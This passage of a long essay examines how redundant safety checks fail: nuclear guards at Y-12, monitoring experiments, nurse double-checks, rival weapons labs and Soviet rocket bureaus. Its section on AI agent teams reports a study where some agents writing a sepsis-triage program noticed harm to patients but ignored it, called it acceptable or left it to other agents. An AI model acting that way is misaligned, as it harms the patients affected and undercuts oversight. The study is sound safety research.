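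Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Extra guards could reduce security if traitors infiltrated the force, while shirking mainly wasted guards and made infiltration worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the facility more vulnerable to a traitor. However, the simulation held the facility's capacity to supervise its guards constant as the force grew, which partly assumes the result. Ghaffarzadegan also reports an objection from another respondent, Apostolakis, who doubted that guards are redundant because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. If it takes ten people to stop an attack, the tenth guard is a necessary member of the team rather than a backup.

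Bunn suggested settling the matter with the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage, in which both sides carry weapons like those in laser tag. The mock attacks would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when they are being tested.

### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. According to the Times Free Press, they hung banners, spray-painted messages and hammered on the wall of the uranium storage building. The plant was spending about $150 million on security that year.

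Two companies shared the job of protecting the site. Babcock and Wilcox ran the plant and looked after its alarms and cameras, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversaw both. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how each layer of this protection failed.

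The guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer inside the storage building checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the protesters cutting through the fences, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance, because workers often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to arrive by car said he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered.

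A fixed camera covering the place where they broke in had been out of order for about six months. The plant could put off repairing it because cameras did not count as critical equipment, and because a guard could go and look whenever an alarm sounded. Federal officials said they couldn't press for repairs while such a substitute was in place. This is close to what Sagan meant by overcompensation. The people responsible for the equipment were in effect relying on the guards, who relied on the equipment in turn and often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

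Federal oversight should have caught this, but the quarterly reports on Y-12's security drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and NNSA rated the site highly. Officials at both NNSA and the plant operator received a daily list of broken equipment, but none of them worked out what the faults meant together. A checker who relies on the word of the party being checked adds little assurance, which is also a concern with outside auditors of AI companies.

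The two contractors also had trouble passing on information. In 2006 the inspector general found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard contractor could have told the plant operator the right size before construction, but did not. Later, the guard contractor raised many concerns about a security upgrade programme. A joint working group judged a number of them significant, but the plant operator's project manager put many off as future enhancements. He or she couldn't say how many had been dealt with by the time of the break-in.

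The Y-12 break-in suggests that dividing a duty between two parties can leave nobody responsible for the whole of it, which was also the inspector general's main criticism of the contracts. It does not show that Y-12 had too many guards. The guard contractor had recently stopped its nightly interior patrols and reduced others to save money, so more guards might well have caught the protesters sooner. Frequent false alarms may also have made the guards complacent.

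Afterwards, the Project On Government Oversight's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* reported that the guard contractor had lost at least three managers and one guard. The guard lost his job for "blatant disregard for the seriousness of the situation", which he denied. NNSA put the guards under the plant operator's contract, but this didn't integrate the two halves of the job. The Project On Government Oversight's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* describes a later inspector general's report, which found that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without developing the comprehensive security management system NNSA had required.

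A month after the break-in, the Department of Energy began an inspection that included a written test of whether the guards had improved. The day before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard official's patrol car. The inspector general's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the leaked material included the answers.

### Watching a machine together

Researchers can measure shirking more directly by counting how often people check a machine. Dietrich Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin and colleagues have done this with a simulated control room at a chemical plant. Participants order chemicals, change coolant and watch an automated system that diagnoses problems. They have to click on the underlying readings to check a diagnosis.

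In the first of these experiments, Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) found that people who thought a crewmate was watching the same system checked it significantly less than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. But those who worked alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could do little better, so the experiment did not settle whether a second person makes up for the lost effort.

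*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) therefore compared the combined work of a pair with that of one person. Each of the 36 participants, nearly all students, had 144 diagnoses to check in about 48 minutes. Those who worked alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, 13 more than one person alone, but this difference was too small to be statistically significant in such a small experiment.

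If both partners had worked as hard as someone working alone, and had skipped diagnoses independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 between them. Reduced effort therefore removed about half of the benefit a second person should have brought. Compared with people working alone, the pairs did best in the first eight minutes or so. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. Forty-eight minutes is too short to know whether this would continue over years of night shifts.

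Because the automated system never failed, that experiment measured checking but not fault detection. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together found no more than one person alone. This resembles the case in the earlier free-riding model where everyone relaxes just enough to cancel the benefit of the extra people.

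In these experiments, partners who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and the pair then did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had earlier found that such feedback at least reduced the loss of effort among 46 participants. An organization can often provide this feedback easily, for example by recording who looked at which reading.

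The participants may have been dividing their time sensibly rather than being lazy. In the 2016 experiment, they were told that only the team's performance on the shared task would count, and each person also had two other tasks to do alone. It made sense to spend less time on the task that someone else was also doing. Cymek and colleagues did not report how people performed on the other tasks, so some of the missing effort may have gone there. A plant that adds a second watcher to a busy control room might therefore get better work on other tasks but not better monitoring.

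### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have far more experience with second checks than laboratories do. Many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. Ideally, each nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. In practice, the first nurse often tells the second what to look for, perhaps by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains five milligrams. Such a check, which researchers call primed, makes it easier for the second nurse to repeat the first one's mistake.

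For *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues searched for every study that had measured the effect of double-checking in hospitals or how often nurses did it. They found 13, but only three were of good quality. None measured whether double-checking prevented harm to patients.

Two of the good studies compared errors with and without a second check. Observers at a Finnish hospital watched 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. In a simulation in the United States, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Pairs who double-checked caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% with a single check, and all of them caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% with a single check. But the simulation included only 43 pairs of nurses, and those who double-checked were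 giving insulin while the others were giving a sedative. Nurses may be warier of insulin even when no second check is required.

The largest trial, on three geriatric wards in Australia, covered 129,234 doses. The recorded error rate was 2.1 per 1,000 doses when nurses double-checked and 3.0 when they did not. These figures came from patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. The error rate also fell on all three wards during the trial. Another trial, of insulin injections, counted errors from anonymous self-reports when nurses double-checked and from medical records when they did not, which probably made double-checking look better than it was.

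In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the prescriptions. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one.

| Where the policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
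|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 | 6.5% |

The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors, so most of the errors were not dangerous. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and either the number of errors or their potential severity. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also doesn't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

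Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, which were mostly of safer medicines, and did so 26% of the time. They made 29 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 37 when they did not, mainly because fewer of the double-checked doses had any error. The nurses who chose to double-check tended to have less than two years' experience, so they may have asked for help when they were unsure. People may pay more attention to a check that a colleague requests because of a real doubt than to one that the rules require thousands of times. But nurses were also more likely to choose a double-check when they weren't multitasking, and that focus could reduce errors by itself.

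Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. Norman warned that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safety measure that stops them from getting their work done. A double-check keeps a colleague from her own patients, and saying the dose aloud is a quick way to finish it. The later review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

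Even when nurses check the right thing, they can fail to see that it is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake. Koyama and colleagues mention diffusion of responsibility as one possible reason for such failures, along with junior nurses' reluctance to correct senior ones and people paying less attention when a task becomes automatic.

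Other evidence favors double-checking. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborns, found that the odds of reporting frequent errors were six times higher in units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs than in units that double-checked every drug. But units that double-checked nothing did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily their staff reported mistakes.

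The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* accepts that good studies are scarce but recommends that hospitals keep independent checks for selected uses. This seems reasonable, since a rare catastrophe that a second nurse prevents would hardly show up in these studies. It also suggests that hospitals require fewer checks and make sure they are independent. Independence matters because a second nurse who always agrees with the first doesn't make the dose any safer.

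### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave a safety problem to each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. The manager gave each programmer a different part of the work, but all nine agents affected whether the finished program was safe, and none had been put in charge of its safety.

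In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more money. In another task, they wrote a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

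On the sepsis task, programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Its teams produced 3 points more misinformation than a single agent, compared with 12 to 17 points more for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

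Another AI model read the records of each run to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did less of all three. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, argued that it was acceptable or said that another agent should deal with it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Both figures reflect only correlations, because the researchers could randomly assign agents to teams but could not control which agents noticed a problem.

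Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried making each programmer get a reviewer's approval before finishing. The reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager, depending on the version. No version worked reliably, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't help either, nor did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models but not others.

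Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, particularly when the manager also wrote a safety specification, which set out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models. The score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

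| Arrangement | Sepsis task, points gained | News task, points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe, and could change anyone's files. A reviewer could only ask for changes to one part. On the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the whole program and fixed problems about as often as a single agent. The specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it didn't lead to more testing or more discoveries of harm. That caution may be why adding the specification to a lead helped further. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, and with Opus 4.6 even the lead and the specification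 together left a gap of 8 points.

The pattern was similar when agents wrote proposals for ten consulting projects, some ethically dubious, such as helping a client get around sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent. When the teams had an ethics lead, who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team, they wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent. The differences were smaller for most of the other models.

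These scores measure which compromise the agents chose, so a safer program also cost more or attracted fewer readers. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's compromise as the right one. This is easier to defend for sepsis than for news, because the sepsis instructions said that a missed case was fatal. They tested only Anthropic's models. Unlike the people in the control-room experiments, the agents had no reason to expect individual feedback, so it is unknown whether expecting it would improve a team of agents as it improved a pair of students.

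## Rival design teams in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Moon programme

Rival engineering teams may compete for decades, much longer than the hour or two for which researchers can watch students or AI agents. During the Cold War, two American laboratories competed to design nuclear weapons, and many of the people involved still think the arrangement worked well. In the 1960s, several Soviet design bureaus fought over how to put a cosmonaut on the Moon, and none succeeded.

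### A second weapons laboratory

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies in the US Air Force wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb. They thought Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, was not doing enough to build one, so they asked for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons programme, and its chairman, Gordon Dean, opposed the idea, as did Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

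Both men later testified that they had changed their minds, partly because a second laboratory already half existed. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, traces that laboratory to a giant particle accelerator that the physicist Ernest Lawrence was building on a disused naval air base at Livermore, near San Francisco. The accelerator, meant to produce material for bombs, never ran without trouble, and prospectors then found so much uranium on the Colorado Plateau that there was little need for it. But the project left the government with a site, and some of Lawrence's young physicists had successfully measured the temperature of a thermonuclear reaction in a 1951 weapons test in the Pacific.

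Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a budget of $600,000. Its first director, Herbert York, expected it mainly to help Los Alamos with measurements. Two years later it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study requested by Congress, gives a simpler account, in which the government founded Livermore to compete with Los Alamos and chartered it to work on deliberately different designs. Hacker's account is based on archives and is probably closer to what officials intended in 1952. If so, much of the rivalry came from a convenient site and an ambitious staff.

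Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953. According to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020), the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, asked, "Where are the new ideas?" His staff were already annoyed that newspapers had wrongly credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb test. Livermore had another disappointing test in 1954. The National Academies' committee regards these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. Hacker also points to the designers' inexperience, which seems fair, since a weak team can fail as often as an original one. Livermore's budget still doubled within a year. If only the more successful laboratory had been funded, Livermore might have closed before any of its designs worked.

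They began work in 1955. The next year, Teller promised the Navy that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile. It would have to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of that power. In *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, an article published by Livermore's old rival Los Alamos, Bartman (2023) credits Livermore with keeping the promise. The Navy deployed Livermore's W47 warhead in 1960.

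The W47 also had a faulty safety mechanism, and by the mid-1960s many of the warheads in service would probably not have exploded. The Navy could see immediately that the W47 was small enough but took years to discover that it was unreliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such failures when a contest rewards what is easy to measure, although a single laboratory in a hurry could have made the same mistake.

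### Fifty contests

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design contests during the Cold War. Each worked with its own branch of Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the non-nuclear parts. The government chose the winning design for engineering and production. Building a prototype for every contest would have cost too much, but when one was built, the designers learned whether their design could be manufactured.

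Nuclear tests made the contests unusually easy to judge, because a laboratory could hardly dispute the result when its bomb fizzled. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992. When a test disappointed, the laboratories shared the results to find the flaw. The National Academies' committee credits the contests with making warheads much smaller and lighter, and with safety improvements such as explosives that are harder to set off by accident.

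In her doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*, the political scientist Sybil Francis found that Los Alamos and Livermore took different approaches despite having essentially identical missions. She attributes this partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work and partly to Livermore's position as the newcomer. Such differences make a second team more useful, as Littlewood and Miller's formula implies. Livermore would also have struggled to justify its existence if it had offered the military the same designs as Los Alamos.

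The rivalry could be bitter. In the late 1980s, a Livermore scientist joked to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." Teller was more relaxed and said the laboratories needed each other to stay honest. For example, when Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible.

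A rival's criticism can also be wrong. Near the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead and advised against building it, calling it unsafe. Washington Monthly reports that this judgement was mistaken and that Los Alamos took it as an insult. Livermore may have been sincere, but Los Alamos had reason to doubt that because the two labs were rivals. Outsiders still gain from the antagonism. Gusterson told the magazine that anyone who wanted to know what was wrong with Livermore's giant laser should ask people at Los Alamos.

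The contests may also have produced more weapons than the country needed. In Markoff's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), Francis argues that the rivalry between the laboratories drove the arms race as much as the Soviet Union did. This claim is hard to prove, since the military still had to order the warheads. But both laboratories depended on new designs for work, and neither had much reason to tell the military that it had enough weapons.

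### Checking each other's weapons

When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, the laboratories lost their best way to settle technical disagreements. They had to judge ageing warheads from old test data, computer simulations and smaller experiments, and they began to review each other's work much more often.

Los Alamos and Livermore made their first big attempt at this kind of review in 1996 and 1997, when two separate teams, one from each laboratory and its branch of Sandia, examined the W76 submarine warhead's design, test history and past inspection results in depth. The laboratories learned a lot but found the process cumbersome, and they replaced it with smaller reviews. In 2001, the government made Livermore responsible for refurbishing the W80, a warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to understand the whole design before they could change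 it, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work.

Since 2008, the laboratories have regularly reviewed each other's weapons through the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Each laboratory's director must write a letter every year reporting whether its weapons are safe and reliable. Before writing it, the director asks a team at the other laboratory to investigate particular questions about each weapon. The team simulates the weapon with its own methods and computer programs, shares its data with the weapon's designers, and reports directly to the director who asked. The designers can respond, and the director considers both views. In 2020, Livermore delivered its assessments of four weapons under this process, the B61, W76, W78 and W88, according to NNSA's *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020).

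Current and former directors told the National Academies' committee that the process works because nobody wins or loses. No funding depends on the result, so a team can admit a doubt without losing a contract to its rival. This removes most of the incentive to withhold information that a contest creates. One weakness is that the director of the laboratory under review chooses the questions. Other government checks include a yearly review for the military command that would use the weapons, and teams from all three laboratories, required by law since 2003, that challenge the designers' assumptions.

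The laboratories also deliberately use different methods. They share a supercomputer at Livermore but write separate programs to simulate explosions, and in 2015 they still used different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. The laboratories have more reason to trust their results when both programs give similar answers, and they look for the cause when the answers differ. The National Academies reported concerns that this independence was eroding as people moved between the laboratories and officials encouraged the laboratories to share programs. Sharing saves money, but a shared program could cause a common-mode failure.

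Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews of nuclear weapons work a year, about half of them entirely internal. The committee concluded that review was "healthy and robust". In one of its examples, internal reviewers at Sandia had missed a mathematical error in a safety signal that helps to control when a weapon can arm, and a British reviewer who had never worked on weapon systems found it. In another, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a method that both adopted. In both cases the most useful reviewer was an outsider with different training, which fits Knight and Leveson's finding that people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

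The committee looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. This evidence is limited because, without nuclear tests, a flaw that both laboratories missed could stay hidden for decades, and the committee relied heavily on examples from the laboratories' own staff. The committee also found few cases where a review had led to a major change. It attributed this to the skill of the designers, who often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review. This is plausible, since people in the control-room experiments also checked more carefully when they expected feedback. But even a correct review may change nothing. Reviewers at Sandia once found that a part was deteriorating but failed to convince the production team to pay for a full solution.

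### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In May 2005, Los Alamos and Livermore began competing again, this time to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress had started to fund the new warhead, which was supposed to be safer and easier to make than the old ones and to need no nuclear test. The contest was to last 18 months and produce the first version, a replacement for the W76. The Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb* describes a Los Alamos manager who couldn't keep people out of the office, and simulations that ran around the clock at Livermore. Each laboratory submitted more than 1,000 pages in March 2006. They then criticized each other's designs and, according to *Dazed and confused by RRW part 4* (2006), a blog post from that summer, went back to work on the suggestions they had received.

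Livermore won in March 2007, about four months later than planned. Officials preferred its design because it stayed closer to warheads that had worked in past tests, so they were more confident in it without a new test. The Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Warhead Design Selected* reports that NNSA, the agency in charge of the laboratories, also planned to develop some features of the Los Alamos design and perhaps add them to Livermore's. These features reportedly included ways to make a stolen warhead useless. At least on paper, the contest therefore gave the government more than either design alone.

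But the contest damaged relations between the people involved. Each team had to criticize the other's design at a large meeting in front of military and NNSA officials, who were the customers. The criticism improved both designs, but because it came early and in public, both laboratories resented how NNSA had run the contest. They still distrusted the agency when the National Academies' committee visited about eight years later. The committee recommended that NNSA publish the requirements and the basis for its choice before work begins. It also recommended letting the two teams' engineers criticize each other's designs and fix the problems before any customer sees them. This would cost almost nothing, and it would give a team less reason to save its criticism until it would do the most damage.

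*The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Medalia, 2009) describes the fight over funding for the warhead, which was never built. NNSA had received about $70 million over three years, but Congress gave it nothing for the programme in 2008, and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009. Critics saw no military need for a new warhead, especially after a study found that the plutonium cores of existing ones should last at least 85 years. The *New York Times* called the programme "make-work" that the weapons laboratories had championed. Losing the contest to Livermore had also given Los Alamos a reason to want another warhead, and Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, the laboratory's home state, responded to Livermore's victory by asking for a second contest.

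The National Academies also wanted more contests, but for training. There had been no full design contest since 1992, and the committee expected that within about a decade no one at either laboratory would have hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon. It proposed that the laboratories compete about every five years to design and build a prototype that would never enter service. A few dozen people would work on each one, mostly with money from the laboratories' existing science and engineering budgets.

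The committee admitted that critics might see this as preparation for a new arms race. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* pointed out that the Reliable Replacement Warhead had aroused similar fears. Greg Mello, who runs a disarmament group in New Mexico, had already made a broader objection in *The Future of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories* (2014). He supported mutual review but thought that two laboratories with the same job would keep inventing new missions to justify themselves. The government could avoid some of this by paying the second laboratory only to check weapons, not to propose them. But the committee worried that a laboratory limited to checking might eventually lose the skills to do it well.

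The laboratories now collaborate more than they compete. Bartman's article describes yearly mutual reviews and work on the W87-1, a Livermore warhead whose plutonium cores and detonators come from Los Alamos. ExchangeMonitor's *National Lab Directors Hint at Competition on W93 Sea-Based Warhead* (2020) reports that both directors avoided the question when reporters asked which laboratory would design the W93, the next submarine warhead. "There's always competition," said Thomas Mason of Los Alamos. Los Alamos later got the job. Mutual review has therefore outlasted the design contests. The worry about skills also remains, and Scheber (2025) argued that inexperienced designers still needed more experimental work to develop their judgement.

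### Three bureaus and one Moon

Soviet engineers worked in design bureaus, state organizations each built around a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and the first man in space. Valentin Glushko's bureau made the engines for Korolev's rockets. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau had begun with cruise missiles and wanted a large part of the space programme. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) is the main history of what followed.

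In the early 1960s, Korolev and Glushko quarrelled over the engines for Korolev's giant new rocket, the N1. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko preferred chemicals that ignite when they touch. These made a very large engine easier to build but were extremely poisonous. A letter translated in *Glushko vs Korolov* (2022) shows that Glushko's bureau did consider alternatives at first. It designed the engine in three versions with different oxidizers and rejected the nitric acid version as the least efficient. An expert commission supported Korolev's plan in 1962, but Glushko still refused to build the engines Korolev wanted.

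Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. According to Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*, Kuznetsov had no experience with big rocket engines, so he used many small ones. The N1's first stage had 30. If one failed, the control system could shut down both it and the engine opposite to keep the rocket flying straight. But each engine could also explode and damage its neighbours, as Sagan had warned about aircraft engines. If each engine had a 1% chance of failing, there was a 26% chance that at least one of the 30 would fail.

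Chelomei, meanwhile, had the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whose son he had hired. In August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had committed the United States to a Moon landing, the Soviet leadership approved one too. It gave the landing to Korolev and a simpler flight around the Moon to Chelomei. Chelomei lost his patron two months later, when Khrushchev fell from power. In 1965 the government also gave Korolev's bureau the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon, but kept Chelomei's rocket to launch it. Chelomei continued to propose his own Moon rocket, with engines by Glushko. Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over the N1.

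There was never enough money for all this, and the bureaus also had to compete with the military's demand for missiles. Korolev saved money and time by not building a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground, although his own head of testing objected. NASA did fire the Saturn V's first stage on the ground. The N1's engines couldn't be reused after firing, so engineers tested two from each batch of six and installed the other four. If one engine in a batch was bad, this test had a two in three chance of missing it.

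The first N1 took off in February 1969 and failed after about a minute because of a fire among the engines. In July, an engine on the second N1 exploded just after lift-off. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* describes how the control system shut down the propulsion and the rocket fell back and wrecked the launch pad. The third N1 rolled out of control in 1971. The fourth, in November 1972, failed a few seconds before its first stage was due to finish firing. The engineers were in effect testing the first stage in flight, and each test destroyed a rocket.

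In 1974 the leadership dismissed Mishin and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau. Glushko stopped work on the N1, though two more of the rockets were nearly ready to fly. His later giant rocket, the Energia, used engines that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen.

The failure had causes beyond the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko. Siddiqi (2014) notes in *Fighting Each Other* that gridlock among managers, limited technology and shortages had plagued the N1 project from the start, though accounts of it keep returning to the two men's personalities. Korolev might have skipped the ground tests even if Glushko had built the engines. The rivalry probably did the most harm by spreading money and talent over several projects without giving the country a second way to land on the Moon. The Soviet leadership never paid for a complete backup, the way NASA later did when it ordered two crew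 capsules.

### Five differences

The table compares the two rivalries on conditions that might explain why one went better than the other.

| Condition | American laboratories | Soviet bureaus |
|---|---|---|
| A stable referee | The government chose, and nuclear tests provided evidence until 1992 | Political leaders chose, and their favourites changed |
| Enough money for both | Livermore grew despite its early failures | Several projects shared too little money to test the N1 properly |
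| Shared data | The laboratories shared the results of failed tests, and now share much more | The N1 largely lost Glushko's experience with large engines |
| Rewards for finding the other's faults | Contests rewarded this, but mutual review doesn't affect funding | Discrediting a rival's rocket could bring in its budget |
| A date for choosing one design | Each formal contest ended in a choice | The choice of 1964 did not end the rivalry |

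The rivalry between Soviet design teams began as a contest and gradually moved towards overlapping work that no one was responsible for. The country's best engine designer did not have to follow the experts' 1962 decision on fuel, and the 1964 decision lasted only as long as its political support. A deadline helps only if whoever judges the contest can make the losing teams accept the result or find them other useful work.

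The Reliable Replacement Warhead shows that these conditions aren't enough. The programme had an official referee, funding for both teams, a planned decision date and a formal exchange of criticism, but it still left both laboratories resentful. When the criticism was made and who heard it also mattered. Most of the conditions also lasted only a few years, because Congress was never committed to building the winner.

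Two cases can't show which of the differences mattered, especially since the tasks also differed. A laboratory that lost the competition for one warhead could compete for the next, so it had a reason to protect its reputation and its relations with its rival. There was only one first landing on the Moon, and the United States had a head start and far more money. People also remember these rivalries because one seems to have succeeded and the other failed, which makes it easy to judge each rivalry by its outcome. Even the American success is hard to measure. Smaller warheads show that competition helped designers meet the military's requirements, but not that it made a serious failure less likely.

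Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from either case. The details of American warheads and many test results remain classified, so outsiders can't count the flaws that contests caused or that mutual review missed. The Soviet Union kept even some participants' names secret until its last years, when journalists and historians could interview them. Much of the Soviet story now comes from memoirs, and *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) is one of the most detailed. Boris Chertok had worked for Korolev, which may be one reason Glushko so often appears as the villain.

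## Two spacecraft for one job: NASA's Commercial Crew Program

When NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it lost its only means of launching astronauts to the International Space Station. It bought seats on Russia's Soyuz instead, for as much as $90 million each, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an article by NASA's Office of Inspector General. In 2014 NASA ordered two capsules, Starliner from Boeing for $4.2 billion and Crew Dragon from SpaceX for $2.6 billion. It wanted one to be available if the other was late or grounded (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026).

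The two capsules have different designs and launch on different rockets, Starliner on the Atlas V and Dragon on SpaceX's Falcon 9. Both American spacecraft that now carry cargo to the station also depend on the Falcon 9, so a fault that grounded it would stop Dragon's crew flights and those cargo deliveries at the same time.

The companies own their capsules and sell rides to NASA, which also sponsored the two-provider plan and decides whether each capsule is safe enough for astronauts. Both companies promised to be ready by 2017. NASA certified Dragon in 2020 but has not yet certified Starliner.

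### Warnings from the empty flights

Starliner first flew without a crew in December 2019. An error in its mission clock made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time and use so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Ten thrusters also failed. In August 2021, before the second flight, 13 of its 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut, and engineers had to replace the service module, which contains most of the propulsion system. Starliner reached the station in May 2022, but three more thrusters failed during the flight.

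Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the investigations of these flights often stopped at the direct cause of a failure or accepted the failure as unexplained. The independent news site NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that he thought some of the diagnoses were wrong.

Ground tests before the 2019 flight had also shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them. According to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA still accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". In the five years before that flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time to redesign a thruster.

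### Losing control near the station

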